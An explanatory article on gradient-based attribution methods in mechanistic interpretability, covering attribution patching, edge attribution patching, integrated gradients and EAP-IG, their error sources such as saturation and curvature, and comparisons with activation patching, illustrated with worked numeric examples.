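# Perturbed gradients in attributing model behaviour to network components

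## How gradients are used to score network components

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its outputs. Much of this work is localisation, the search for the parts of a language model that produce a particular behaviour, such as recalling a fact. A large model has too many parts to test one by one, so researchers often score them all together using a gradient, the rate at which a measure of the output changes as each internal quantity changes. The ordinary gradient on the original prompt often gives poor scores, so researchers have tried many substitutes. Some take the gradient on another input or at other internal values. Others change the rules for passing the gradient backward through the network. *Perturbed gradient* is an umbrella term for both kinds of substitute.

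### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, for each token position, carries a vector of numbers called the residual stream from layer to layer. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it back in, so the residual stream at any layer is the sum of the token's initial vector and all earlier updates. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, this additivity lets researchers split the model's computation into contributions from separate components.

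Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes three vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. The match between the query at one position and the key at another gives a raw score, and a softmax (a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one) converts the raw scores into attention weights. The head then outputs the sum of the values, each multiplied by its attention weight.

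The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. It maps the residual stream to a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and maps the result back. Each entry of the longer vector is a neuron. Before a vector enters a head or an MLP, a normalisation step usually rescales it to a standard size. After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream into logits, one number for each possible next token. A higher logit means a more probable token.

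A component is any part of the network that receives a score. It may be a whole head, a single query vector, a neuron, a learned feature (a pattern of activation that researchers extract with a separately trained model) or a connection between two parts. A component's activation is the number or vector it produces on a given prompt.

### Clean and corrupted prompts

The standard worked example is indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. Across 100,000 examples, the model gave the recipient's name a higher probability than the giver's 99.3% of the time. They traced most of this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads, where a circuit is a small set of components that together carry out a behaviour.

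To find such heads, researchers compare two matched prompts. Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, which gave the gradient method its name, uses the clean prompt "When John and Mary went to the store ...", whose answer is "Mary". The corrupted prompt changes only the giver, from John to Mary, so the answer becomes "John". The output score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which should be positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one.

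The choice of prompt pair determines which components the experiment can find. Both prompts are in English, have the same grammar and call for a name, so a component that responds only to these shared features has about the same activation on each and scores near zero, however much the model depends on it. A different pair can reveal other components. For instance, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, suggest replacing the giver's name with a third name to find the components that respond to a name being repeated.

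### Measuring a component's effect

Activation patching is the direct test. A researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and stores the activations. Then the researcher runs it on the clean prompt, overwrites one component's activation with the stored value, lets the rest of the network recompute, and records how far the output score has moved. Writing $M$ for the output score and $n$ for the component, the measured effect is

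$$I(n) = M(\text{clean run with } n \text{ set to its corrupted value}) - M(\text{clean run}).$$

If overwriting one head brings the logit difference down from 3 to 1, that head's effect is −2. (Researchers also patch in the opposite direction, from clean into corrupted, which tests something slightly different.)

Each component needs its own forward pass, or run of the model. This is manageable for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. But researchers often want to know at which token position a component matters, so they have to test each component separately at every position. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron nodes this way for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Testing them all would take 2.7 billion forward passes, and averaging over many prompt pairs would mean repeating the tests for each pair.

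### Attribution patching

Attribution patching replaces all those runs with one estimate from calculus. Take a single component with clean activation $a$ and corrupted activation $a + \delta$, and hold everything that does not depend on it at its clean value. The output score is then a function of that one activation, and a Taylor expansion, which Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write out in full, gives

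$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \dots$$

Here $\nabla_a M$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the activation, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope itself changes. Attribution patching keeps the first term and drops the rest:

$$\hat{I}(n) = (a_n^{\text{corrupted}} - a_n^{\text{clean}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_n}\right|_{\text{clean}}.$$

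The formula multiplies how far the activation would move by how steeply the score changes with the activation at the clean prompt. For a vector, the formula multiplies entry by entry and sums the products. The derivative in this formula is the *clean gradient*, which ordinary backpropagation computes on the clean prompt.

Attribution patching saves compute by using backpropagation, which computes gradients by working from the output back to the input. Along the way, backpropagation produces the derivative of the score with respect to every intermediate activation. Training uses these derivatives only to compute those of the weights, but attribution patching keeps them. Two forward passes (one per prompt) and one backward pass therefore give an estimate for every component on that pair of prompts. Nanda calculates that in GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, patching each head at each position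 of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. The gradient method takes about as much compute as four forward passes, so it is roughly 30,000 times faster.

In a linear model the estimate is exact. Suppose two components A and B have activations $a$ and $b$, and the score is $M = 2a + 5b$. On the clean prompt $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, so $M = 11$; on the corrupted prompt $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. Patching A alone gives $2 + 5 = 7$, an effect of −4. Patching B alone gives 6, an effect of −5. The gradient is 2 for A and 5 for B at every point, and multiplying each gradient by the change in activation gives the same effects, $2 \times (1 - 3) = -4$ and $5 \times (0 - 1) = -5$. B ranks higher even though A's activation changed twice as much, because the score responds more steeply to B.

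Nanda lists five sources of nonlinearity in transformers: the attention softmax, the neurons' activation functions, the multiplication of values by attention weights, normalisation, and the final softmax that turns logits into probabilities. Nonlinearity can make the gradient estimate very inaccurate. If B's contribution in the example instead levels off once $b$ reaches 1, so that $M = 2a + 5\min(b, 1)$, and $b$ is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching B still lowers the score by 5. But the function is flat at $b = 3$, so the gradient and the estimate are both zero, and B drops from first place to last. A flat region like this is called saturation, and a component that has a large measured effect but a low rank is a false negative.

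The output score can cause the same problem by itself. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, point out that one popular score, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the patched model's predictions have moved from its unpatched ones. The divergence is zero on the unpatched run and can never be negative, so that run is at its minimum, where every gradient is zero and every component would score zero. They used logit differences and other task-specific scores instead.

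### Scoring connections

Researchers also score the edges between components, because a list of important heads doesn't show which heads feed into which. An edge runs from an earlier component $u$ to a later component $v$, and patching it means changing $u$'s contribution to the input of $v$ while every other component still receives $u$'s clean output. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, so an estimate that needs less compute is even more useful for edges than for components.

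Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed and colleagues introduced as a method for finding circuits, uses the formula

$$\hat{I}(u \to v) = (a_u^{\text{corrupted}} - a_u^{\text{clean}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial x_v}\right|_{\text{clean}},$$

where $x_v$ is the input to $v$. An attention head has separate query, key and value inputs, each with its own gradient. The activation difference comes from the start of the edge and the gradient from its end. One backward pass is still enough, because $x_v$ is a sum of the outputs of earlier components: a small change in any one of them moves $x_v$ by the same amount, so all edges into $v$ share one gradient. EAP then takes the absolute value of each score, averages over prompt pairs, and keeps the $k$ highest edges as the circuit. The cost falls from one forward pass per edge to what *Beyond Patching* (2026) puts at a small constant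 number of passes.

### Where the idea came from

Scoring components by the product of an activation and a gradient predates interpretability work on language models. The method comes from pruning, which deletes parts of a network to make it smaller and faster. According to *Pruning by Explaining* (2019), the early methods "optimal brain damage" and "optimal brain surgeon" used second-order Taylor expansions to choose which parameters to delete, and later methods used only the first-order term. One later method, in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016), builds the score of a feature map from its activation times the gradient of the cost. This is attribution patching with the corrupted activation set to zero. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) uses the same product to find circuits in image networks.

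Nanda developed the version with two prompts at the AI company Anthropic in February and March 2022, with Chris Olah and others, and later published it as an unfinished project. This version added the corrupted prompt, so the estimate measures the effect of one controlled difference between inputs rather than of deleting a component. The write-up already included a formula for edges. Nanda took the gradient on the corrupted prompt because the method patched activations from the clean prompt into the corrupted one, whereas Syed and colleagues and Kramár and colleagues took it on the clean prompt.

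### Two ways to perturb a gradient

The saturated example shows how the two families of perturbed gradient differ. B's activation goes from 3 to 0, and the true effect is −5.

One remedy is to take the ordinary derivative at the corrupted value, $b = 0$, instead. The slope there is 5, so the estimate is $5 \times (-3) = -15$, which is three times too large but no longer zero. Averaging the slope over the whole path from 3 to 0 gives the exact effect. The slope is zero for the first two thirds of the path and 5 for the last third, so the average is $5/3$ and the estimate is $5/3 \times (-3) = -5$. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) applies this idea by averaging the gradient over several points on the straight line between the initial token vectors of the corrupted and clean prompts.

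The other remedy stays at the clean prompt and changes the backward rules. When backpropagation reaches the function that levels off, it would normally multiply by that function's slope, which is zero. A modified rule could instead multiply by the ratio of the function's output to its input, here 1/3. The coefficient for B becomes 5/3 and the estimate is again −5. This works only because the corrupted value is zero. If it were 1, patching would have no effect and the path average would correctly give 0, but the ratio rule would give −10/3, because the ratio doesn't depend on how the function behaves between the two activations.

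Relevance patching (RelP) belongs to this second family. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes it as keeping the activation difference but replacing the gradient with a signal from layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of backward rules that preserve the total attribution from layer to layer. Other methods use a stop-gradient, which treats a computed quantity as a constant during backpropagation. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Circuit Tracer, a tool for drawing graphs of interacting features, applies stop-gradients to attention patterns and normalisation denominators. All these methods change only the backward pass, so the network's outputs stay the same.

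A gradient taken at another point is still a true derivative of the model, but the model may never produce the activations at that point on a real prompt. A modified backward pass uses the activations from the actual clean run, but its result is generally not the derivative of the model. The two approaches therefore need different kinds of justification.

### Ranking first, checking afterwards

Researchers mostly use the estimates to decide which components to test. Kramár and colleagues sort the components by the absolute value of their estimates, then run activation patching from the top of the list for as long as the budget allows. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, call checking the largest estimates a strong baseline under a limited budget, but add that a large effect does not imply a large error.

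In this use, a false negative is much worse than a false positive. A false positive, a component with a high estimate and little real effect, wastes one forward pass, and the check exposes it. A false negative is among the millions of components that nobody patches, and finding it could mean patching them all. Kramár and colleagues therefore judge a method by the total number of forward passes it takes to find and confirm the components with the largest true effects. By that measure, a perturbed gradient does no harm if it makes every estimate three times too large, since the order stays the same, but it does a lot of harm if it pushes one important head to the bottom of the list.

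Basic EAP keeps the top $k$ edges without testing them, so any false positives among them end up in the circuit. Syed and colleagues recommend following it with a slower algorithm that tests the surviving edges by patching. Even components that have each passed a patching test are only candidates, because each test changed one component and left the others alone. To confirm a circuit, Heimersheim and Nanda advise patching everything outside it at once, over a wide range of prompts, and checking whether the behaviour survives.

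## How far the clean gradient is from the measured effect

Attribution patching is exact in a linear model, so its error in a transformer comes entirely from curvature in the output score. Subtracting the estimate from the measured effect leaves the terms of the Taylor expansion that attribution patching drops. Zhang and Wang write this error as

$$E = \Delta - \hat{\Delta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \Phi(\delta).$$

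Here $\Delta$ is the measured effect of patching one component, $\hat{\Delta}$ is the estimate, $\delta$ is the change in activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives at the clean activation. The product $\delta^\top H \delta$ is the curvature of the score in the direction of the patch, multiplied by the squared length of $\delta$.

The remainder $\Phi(\delta)$ exists because the curvature itself changes between the clean and the corrupted activation. If $L_3$ is the fastest rate at which $H$ changes along the straight line between them, and $\|\delta\|$ is the length of $\delta$, then

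$$|\Phi(\delta)| \le \tfrac{1}{6} L_3 \|\delta\|^3.$$

Halving $\delta$ would halve the estimate, quarter the quadratic term and cut the bound on the remainder to an eighth, so the estimate is reliable for small enough patches. But the prompt pair fixes the size of $\delta$, and swapping a name can change an activation a lot. Zhang and Wang estimated $L_3$ by probing the curvature at three points along each path. With this value of $L_3$, the bound held for 82% of component–prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. But the remainder isn't always small. For indirect object identification in Pythia-410M, adding the quadratic term made the estimate worse.

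### Concave and convex curves

Suppose the score depends on a single activation $a$, which is 0 on the clean prompt and 2 on the corrupted one. A concave score, $M = 6a - a^2$, and a convex one, $M = 6a + a^2$, both have a slope of 6 at $a = 0$, so attribution patching estimates an effect of $6 \times 2 = 12$ for both. The measured effect is 8 for the concave score and 16 for the convex one.

The concave curve flattens as it rises, so the tangent at the clean point lies above it and the estimate is 4 too large. The convex curve steepens, so the tangent lies below it and the estimate is 4 too small. The second derivatives are constant at −2 and 2, so half the second derivative times $\delta^2$ gives the exact errors, −4 and 4, measured as the true effect minus the estimate. Two components like these would tie in a ranking by estimated effect, even though one has twice the effect of the other.

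The direction of the patch also matters. If the corrupted value is −2, the concave score falls by 16 while the estimate is a fall of 12, so the same curve now gives an estimate that is too small. Saturation is an extreme case of this underestimate. A function that rises and then levels off is concave, and patching moves the activation back down the slope. The first and second derivatives are both zero at the clean point, so the quadratic term is zero and the remainder makes up the whole error.

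### Comparisons with activation patching

In an early comparison from 2023, Syed and colleagues plotted each edge's score under edge attribution patching against its measured effect. They used a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, because patching every edge in a larger model would have taken too much compute. A straight line through the scores explained about a quarter of the variation in the effects ($R^2 = 0.27$). The line had a slope of 0.531, from which they concluded that attribution patching makes edges look about twice as important as they are.

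That reading of the slope is doubtful. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. An $R^2$ of 0.27 means a correlation of about 0.52, which is close to the slope, so the ratio of the spreads must be close to 1. The scores were about as spread out as the measured effects, and the low slope mostly reflects how poorly the two agreed, which halving every score would not have fixed.

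Syed and colleagues also examined outliers by moving an edge's activation gradually from its clean to its corrupted value. For the most extreme outlier, the logit difference rose along a concave curve, so the tangent overestimated the increase. The other outliers they examined were all edges starting at the model's embeddings, the initial token vectors. They suggest that a weighted average of two embeddings is an unusual input for the model. Despite the weak correlation, on two of three tasks edge attribution patching recovered previously published circuits better than a search based on activation patching. Finding a circuit requires separating important edges from unimportant ones, which is easier than estimating each edge's effect.

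Zhang and Wang made the comparison in larger models and for several types of component. The median error for attention heads was 4% to 7% across four models, but for the whole residual stream it was 42% to 45% in the two models they tested. Errors were often larger than the median for the heads with the largest measured effects. The average error for the top five heads was between 7% and 69% of the full range of effects across fourteen combinations of model and task.

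They also compared rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The value of $\tau$ ranged from 0.35 for indirect object identification in Pythia-410M to 0.72 for factual recall in Gemma-2-2B. Attribution patching therefore put about 68% of pairs of heads in the right order in the first case and 86% in the second. A fairly good overall ranking can still contain a serious false negative. In GPT-2, head 11 of layer 4, which detects repeated tokens, had the seventh-largest measured effect on indirect object identification, at 0.765. Attribution patching estimated this effect at 0.174, which ranked the head 27th.

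Agreement can also differ sharply between two models that do the same job. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) studied two models that control robots from camera images and a written instruction. They sampled 10,000 steps from recorded demonstrations and corrupted the instructions in five ways, such as replacing a word with a synonym, reversing a direction or deleting the whole instruction. The components were the layers of the module that generates the robot's actions, and the score was a loss comparing the module's output with the demonstration. They patched clean activations into the corrupted run and took the gradient there, so they tested the same linear approximation, but around the corrupted activations instead of the clean ones.

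For GR00T N1.7, the attribution patching estimates closely matched the measured effects, with a Pearson correlation of 0.946 and a rank correlation of 0.972. For π0.5, neither correlation was significant, with a Pearson correlation of 0.089 (p = 0.49) and a rank correlation of 0.097. The corruption that reversed directions was part of the reason. Attribution patching estimated larger positive effects for it than for any other corruption in π0.5, while activation patching measured negative effects. Excluding it raised the rank correlation to 0.251, which was still not significant, and barely changed the Pearson correlation.

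Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that nonlinearities build up over the layers between a component and the output. That may be part of the explanation, but the approximation worked well in GR00T N1.7, whose module has 32 layers. The two models also differ in how the instruction reaches the action module and in many other ways, so the study can't identify the cause. It does show that good agreement in one model is weak evidence that agreement will be good in another.

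### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the clean gradient's error comes from the network downstream of the component, rather than from the function nearest it. For a neuron with input $z$ and activation function $f$, they compared the local curvature, $f''(z)$, with the second derivative of the final score with respect to $z$, which includes the response of the rest of the network. The network-level curvature was 2 to 66 times larger across three model families, and the correlation between the two was 0.04. Using $f''(z)$ to correct the estimates produced errors above 750%.

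This conclusion is probably too strong for neurons. By the chain rule, the local part of the network-level curvature is $f''(z)$ multiplied by the slope of the score with respect to the neuron's output. As they describe it, the comparison leaves out that slope. The score can depend far more on one neuron than on another with the same $f''(z)$, and that alone could keep the correlation near zero. Their measurements also suggest that the activation function matters. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35% for patches just before the activation function and 4% for patches just after it.

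Normalisation is another possible reason the clean gradient differs from the measured effect. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaced each normalisation step in GPT-2 with a fixed linear scaling and fine-tuned the model to work without it. They compared attribution patching with activation patching on 480 indirect object identification prompts, in GPT-2 Small with and without normalisation. They patched the residual stream before each layer, where attribution patching is known to do badly.

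Removing normalisation made no clear difference to the error, which rose by 0.026 on average with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers. It did remove the error from a simpler estimate of each head's direct contribution to the logits, which had been off by 49%. Normalisation therefore causes the error along the direct path to the output, but other nonlinearities seem to cause most of it once a patch passes through later layers. This is one task in one small model, and patching the whole residual stream may behave differently from patching a single head.

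### Patterns in the errors

Zhang and colleagues found that a few components account for most of the total error. In an example on GPT-2, the top four accounted for 80% of it. The total may also be small. For individual neurons in Gemma-2-9B, the summed errors were only 1.4% to 1.8% of the summed effects.

Errors on the same prompt also tend to share a sign. In Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of the neurons in a layer had errors of the same sign in 43% to 51% of cases, depending on the task. With 14,336 neurons per layer, independent random signs would almost never produce such a majority. The agreement was stronger for attention heads in two Qwen models after averaging over prompts. Their errors added up to 81% to 96% of the total they would have reached if all had shared a sign.

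Finally, a component's error tends to recur from prompt to prompt. When Zhang and colleagues split their calibration prompts into halves, the correlation between a head's errors in each half was 0.57 to 0.81. But they measured the heads with the largest estimates first, so these correlations are weak evidence about heads with small estimates, where the false negatives are.

### Which errors change the ranking

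Four components with made-up effects show what different errors do to a ranking by absolute value.

| | A | B | C | D | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured effect | −6 | 5 | −2 | 1 | A, B, C, D |
| Every estimate doubled | −12 | 10 | −4 | 2 | A, B, C, D |
| 2 added to every estimate | −4 | 7 | 0 | 3 | B, A, D, C |
| One large error, on A | −0.5 | 5 | −2 | 1 | B, C, D, A |

Multiplying every estimate by the same positive factor preserves the order of their absolute values, but adding the same number to every estimate can change it. Adding a positive number, for example, enlarges positive estimates and moves negative ones closer to zero. If the number is small compared with the largest effects, it will mostly reorder components near zero, which matters little. Errors that share a sign but differ in size can change the order more.

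Errors concentrated in a few components are the main threat to a ranking. They leave most components in order but move a few a long way, as with the GPT-2 head that fell from 7th to 27th. Averaging signed estimates over many prompts shrinks errors that vary randomly around zero, but it doesn't remove errors that recur, so a component ranked too low on each prompt will also be ranked too low in the average.

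Average error is a poor guide to the quality of a ranking. In one test on Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues used a learned rule to choose which heads to check by activation patching. Compared with checking the heads with the largest estimates, the rule lowered the average error by 11% but recovered a smaller share of the ten most important heads, 97.0% instead of 99.2%.

### Five sources of error

Perturbed gradients target five more specific problems. Kramár and colleagues identified two of them, saturation and cancellation, as causes of false negatives. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) addresses the other three.

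- Saturation leaves the gradient near zero although the patch has a large effect.
- Cancellation between routes occurs when a component's direct effect on the output nearly offsets its effect through later layers, so a small error in one of them can wipe out most of the estimate.
- Redundancy in attention occurs when several strongly attended positions carry similar information, so reducing attention to one of them shifts weight to the others and barely changes the output.
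- Rescaling by normalisation occurs when removing one component's contribution shrinks the residual stream, so the normalisation step enlarges the remaining contributions and partly makes up for the loss.
- Double counting at products occurs when two multiplied quantities both depend on the same component, so the gradient adds up the effects through each and, if the patch sets the component to zero, can give twice the true change.

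Redundancy and rescaling also reduce the effect that activation patching measures, because the rest of the network compensates when a single component changes. A method that corrects for them estimates the effect of changing several components together, so its scores can move further from the measured effects of single components.

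## Taking the gradient at other points

The simplest way to perturb a gradient is to run standard backpropagation at a different point, such as the corrupted prompt. Other methods average the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted prompts, or over random variations of one of them. Researchers introduced most of these methods to address saturation at the clean prompt.

### The gradient on the corrupted prompt

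Researchers can patch in two directions. Noising starts from the clean run and gives one component its corrupted activation, which roughly tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising starts from the corrupted run and gives one component its clean activation, which roughly tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

A linear estimate should start from the run that the patch changes. Noising therefore calls for the clean gradient, and denoising for the corrupted one:

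$$\hat{I}_{\text{denoise}}(n) = (a_n^{\text{clean}} - a_n^{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_n}\right|_{\text{corrupted}}.$$

Noising and denoising can give completely different results for the same component. Suppose the score is $M = ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are the activations of components A and B, and both are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Noising A lowers the score from 1 to 0. Denoising A leaves the score at 0, because $b$ is still 0. Now suppose either component is enough, so $M = a + b - ab$. Noising A leaves the score at 1, because $b$ is still 1, but denoising A raises it from 0 to 1.

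In both models, the clean gradient predicts the noising effect exactly, and the corrupted gradient predicts the denoising effect exactly. Using the corrupted gradient to predict noising effects would miss A's effect in the model that needs both components and predict a nonexistent effect for A in the model that needs only one. The corrupted gradient differs from the clean one because all the other components have changed as well as the one being scored.

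Kramár and colleagues concentrated on noising, partly because automated searches for circuits work by noising more and more of the model. They also tried denoising on indirect object identification in Pythia-12B. AtP\*, their improved version of attribution patching, ranked components notably worse for denoising than for noising, and they had no satisfactory explanation. Saturation in the patched head's own softmax is probably not the reason, because AtP\* recomputes the attention weights exactly when it scores a query or key. They describe the evidence as preliminary, and it comes from a single task.

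### A saturated component

This example compares the gradients for a saturated component. The output score is a logistic sigmoid of the component's activation $z$, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, which rises from 0 to 1 and is almost flat at both ends. The activation is $z = 6$ on the clean prompt and $z = 0$ on the corrupted one. Nothing else affects the score, so noising and denoising measure the same change with opposite signs.

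Patching lowers the score from 0.9975 to 0.5, a change of −0.4975. The slope of the sigmoid is $\sigma(z)(1 - \sigma(z))$, about 0.0025 at $z = 6$ and 0.25 at $z = 0$. Multiplying the clean gradient by the activation difference of −6 gives −0.015, about 3% of the true change. The corrupted gradient gives −1.5, about three times the true change.

Averaging the gradient instead means dividing the interval from 0 to 6 into five equal parts and taking the slope at the middle of each. The slopes at $z = 0.6$, 1.8, 3.0, 4.2 and 5.4 are 0.2288, 0.1217, 0.0452, 0.0146 and 0.0045. Their average is 0.0829, and multiplying by −6 gives −0.498.

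If a second component affects the score linearly, with an effect of −0.10, every gradient estimates that effect correctly. The order of the two components still depends on which gradient is used.

| | Sigmoid component | Linear component | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured effect | −0.4975 | −0.10 | Sigmoid |
| Clean gradient | −0.015 | −0.10 | Linear |
| Corrupted gradient | −1.5 | −0.10 | Sigmoid |
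| Average at five midpoints | −0.498 | −0.10 | Sigmoid |

The corrupted gradient ranks the components correctly here, but it would still wrongly put the sigmoid component first if the linear component had an effect of −1. It also works only because the corrupted value lies on the steep part of the curve. If the clean value were 0 and the corrupted value 6, the corrupted gradient, rather than the clean one, would miss the sigmoid component.

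Attention contains this function because, as Kramár and colleagues point out, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid when only one key changes. The raw scores at the other positions stay the same, so the weight on the changed position is $\sigma(s - c)$, where $s$ is its raw score and $c$ is a constant that depends on the other scores. A head that gives one token 99.75% of its attention is at $z = 6$ in the example. For a prompt pair about cities and countries in Pythia-12B, many of attribution patching's false negatives were queries and keys whose patches greatly changed the attention weights, which fits this explanation.

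### Integrated gradients

Averaging the gradient along a path comes from integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017 to score the inputs of a network, such as pixels or tokens. The method compares an input $x$ with a baseline $x'$ and moves all the input features from one to the other in a straight line. The score of feature $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial M\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha,$$

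where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the way from the baseline to the input. In practice, researchers replace the integral with an average over a few values of $\alpha$.

With the exact integral, the scores of all the features add up to $M(x) - M(x')$, a property known as completeness. By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\partial M/\partial x_i$ as $\alpha$ increases. Integrating this rate over the whole path gives the total change in the output. Each term in the sum integrates to one feature's score, so the scores add up to that total.

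Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided between components. In the model where both components are necessary, $M = ab$, the slope for $a$ at a fraction $\alpha$ of the path is $b = \alpha$, which averages ½. A and B therefore each score ½, and the scores add up to 1. But noising either component changes $M$ by 1, and denoising either changes it by 0, so ½ matches neither effect. In the model where one component is enough, the slope for $a$ is $1 - \alpha$, which also averages ½. Integrated gradients therefore gives the same scores for both models, even though the effects of noising and denoising are swapped between them.

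A path can recover the effect of a single component if only that component changes along it. Zhang and Wang used this version as an upper limit on accuracy, changing one attention head at a time while keeping all other activations clean. With enough points, it gives the same effect as activation patching. But with ten points per head, the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B require 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Activation patching needs only one forward pass per head, so this version takes more computation than the method it is meant to approximate.

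### EAP-IG

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, moved everything at once instead. They noticed that edge attribution patching has nearly the same form as an older method for scoring inputs, whose problem with zero gradients integrated gradients was meant to solve. Their method, EAP-IG, scores the edge from $u$ to $v$ as

$$\hat{I}_{\text{IG}}(u \to v) = (a_u^{\text{corrupted}} - a_u^{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial x_v}\right|_{e^{\text{corrupted}} + \frac{k}{m}\left(e^{\text{clean}} - e^{\text{corrupted}}\right)}.$$

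Here $e$ is the list of token embeddings for the whole prompt, $x_v$ is the input to component $v$, and $m$ is the number of steps. The activation difference is the same as in ordinary edge attribution patching. At each step, the method blends the two prompts' embeddings, runs the model on the blend, and backpropagates to get the gradient at every component's input. It then averages these gradients over the steps.

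The method blends the clean and corrupted prompts position by position, so it needs a corrupted prompt that lines up with the clean one, as *Beyond Patching* notes. Where the names differ, a halfway point is half "John" and half "Mary", which is not a token the model receives in normal use.

The method takes $m$ forward and backward passes, however many edges the model has. Hanna and colleagues used $m = 5$. They tried values from 2 to 50 on three tasks with GPT-2 small and found that every value above 2 gave circuits of similar quality. For scoring inputs, the usual recommendation is 20 to 300 steps.

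They suggest two reasons why so few steps are enough. One is that the clean and corrupted prompts are close together, whereas image applications often use a black image as the baseline. The other is that finding a good circuit may not require an accurate integral. Their comparison with activation patching supports the second reason. EAP-IG's scores correlated better with the measured effects than basic EAP's did, but its errors were only slightly smaller on most tasks, and not consistently so.

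They judged the circuits by faithfulness, the share of the behaviour that remains when every edge outside the circuit carries its corrupted activation. On subject–verb agreement, where the model chooses between verbs such as "is" and "are", basic EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they were allowed 1,000 edges. It had missed the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP, which the behaviour depends on heavily. EAP-IG gave this edge a high score, and its circuits were faithful with far fewer edges.

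Averaging also makes the Kullback–Leibler divergence usable as the output score, because the divergence's gradient is zero on the clean prompt but not on a blended one. Researchers can therefore apply EAP-IG to any task without choosing a right and a wrong answer.

### Interpolating inputs or activations

EAP-IG moves the token embeddings in a straight line, but the activations inside the model don't necessarily follow one. This matters because the formula still multiplies the average gradient by the total activation difference.

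Suppose an input $x$ goes from 0 on the corrupted prompt to 1 on the clean one, a component computes $a = x^2$, and the score is $M = a^2$. Both $a$ and $M$ then go from 0 to 1. The slope of the score with respect to $a$ is $2a$. If $x$ moves evenly from 0 to 1, the slope is $2x^2$ and averages ⅔, so the estimate has size ⅔ instead of 1. Using more steps won't fix this, because ⅔ is the exact value of the integral. If $a$ itself moves evenly from 0 to 1, the slope averages 1 and the estimate is correct.

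The error comes from giving every step the same weight. The activation hardly moves near $x = 0$ and moves quickly near $x = 1$. A related method, conductance, multiplies each gradient by how far the activation moves during that step, and gives 1 in this example. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes the EAP-IG formula as an equal-weight approximation to conductance.

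The example also shows that the scores of internal components need not add up to the total change when the token embeddings move in a straight line, as in Hanna and colleagues' version of EAP-IG. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that EAP-IG satisfies completeness, but their formula moves the receiving component's own input in a straight line instead.

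Interpolating activations takes more compute. According to Hanna and colleagues, a 2024 method by Marks and colleagues interpolates one block at a time, because changing an early block would alter the activations of later ones. A 12-layer model has 24 attention and MLP blocks, so using five points for each would take 120 runs instead of 5. All the components in a block are still interpolated together, so the scores can include interactions within the block.

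Miller and colleagues avoid the extra runs by mixing in corrupted activations throughout the model at once. A late component then receives partly corrupted inputs, and the method mixes that component's output with the corrupted value again. Hanna and colleagues compared the versions on six tasks. Their own version did about as well as the slower block-by-block method, and better than the simultaneous one on every task except indirect object identification. Interpolating activations therefore made little practical difference for finding circuits in GPT-2 small, despite its theoretical advantage.

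### Choosing the points

Hanna and colleagues also tested a much simpler average, which Nanda had suggested:

$$\hat{I}_{\text{two ends}}(u \to v) = (a_u^{\text{corrupted}} - a_u^{\text{clean}}) \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial x_v}\right|_{\text{clean}} + \left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial x_v}\right|_{\text{corrupted}}\right).$$

It needs only two backward passes and never runs the model on a blended prompt. EAP-IG with five steps clearly beat it only on subject–verb agreement. Seth and colleagues include it in their software library CircuitKIT, along with a version of EAP-IG that interpolates activations, but they list both as research methods that they have validated only on GPT-2.

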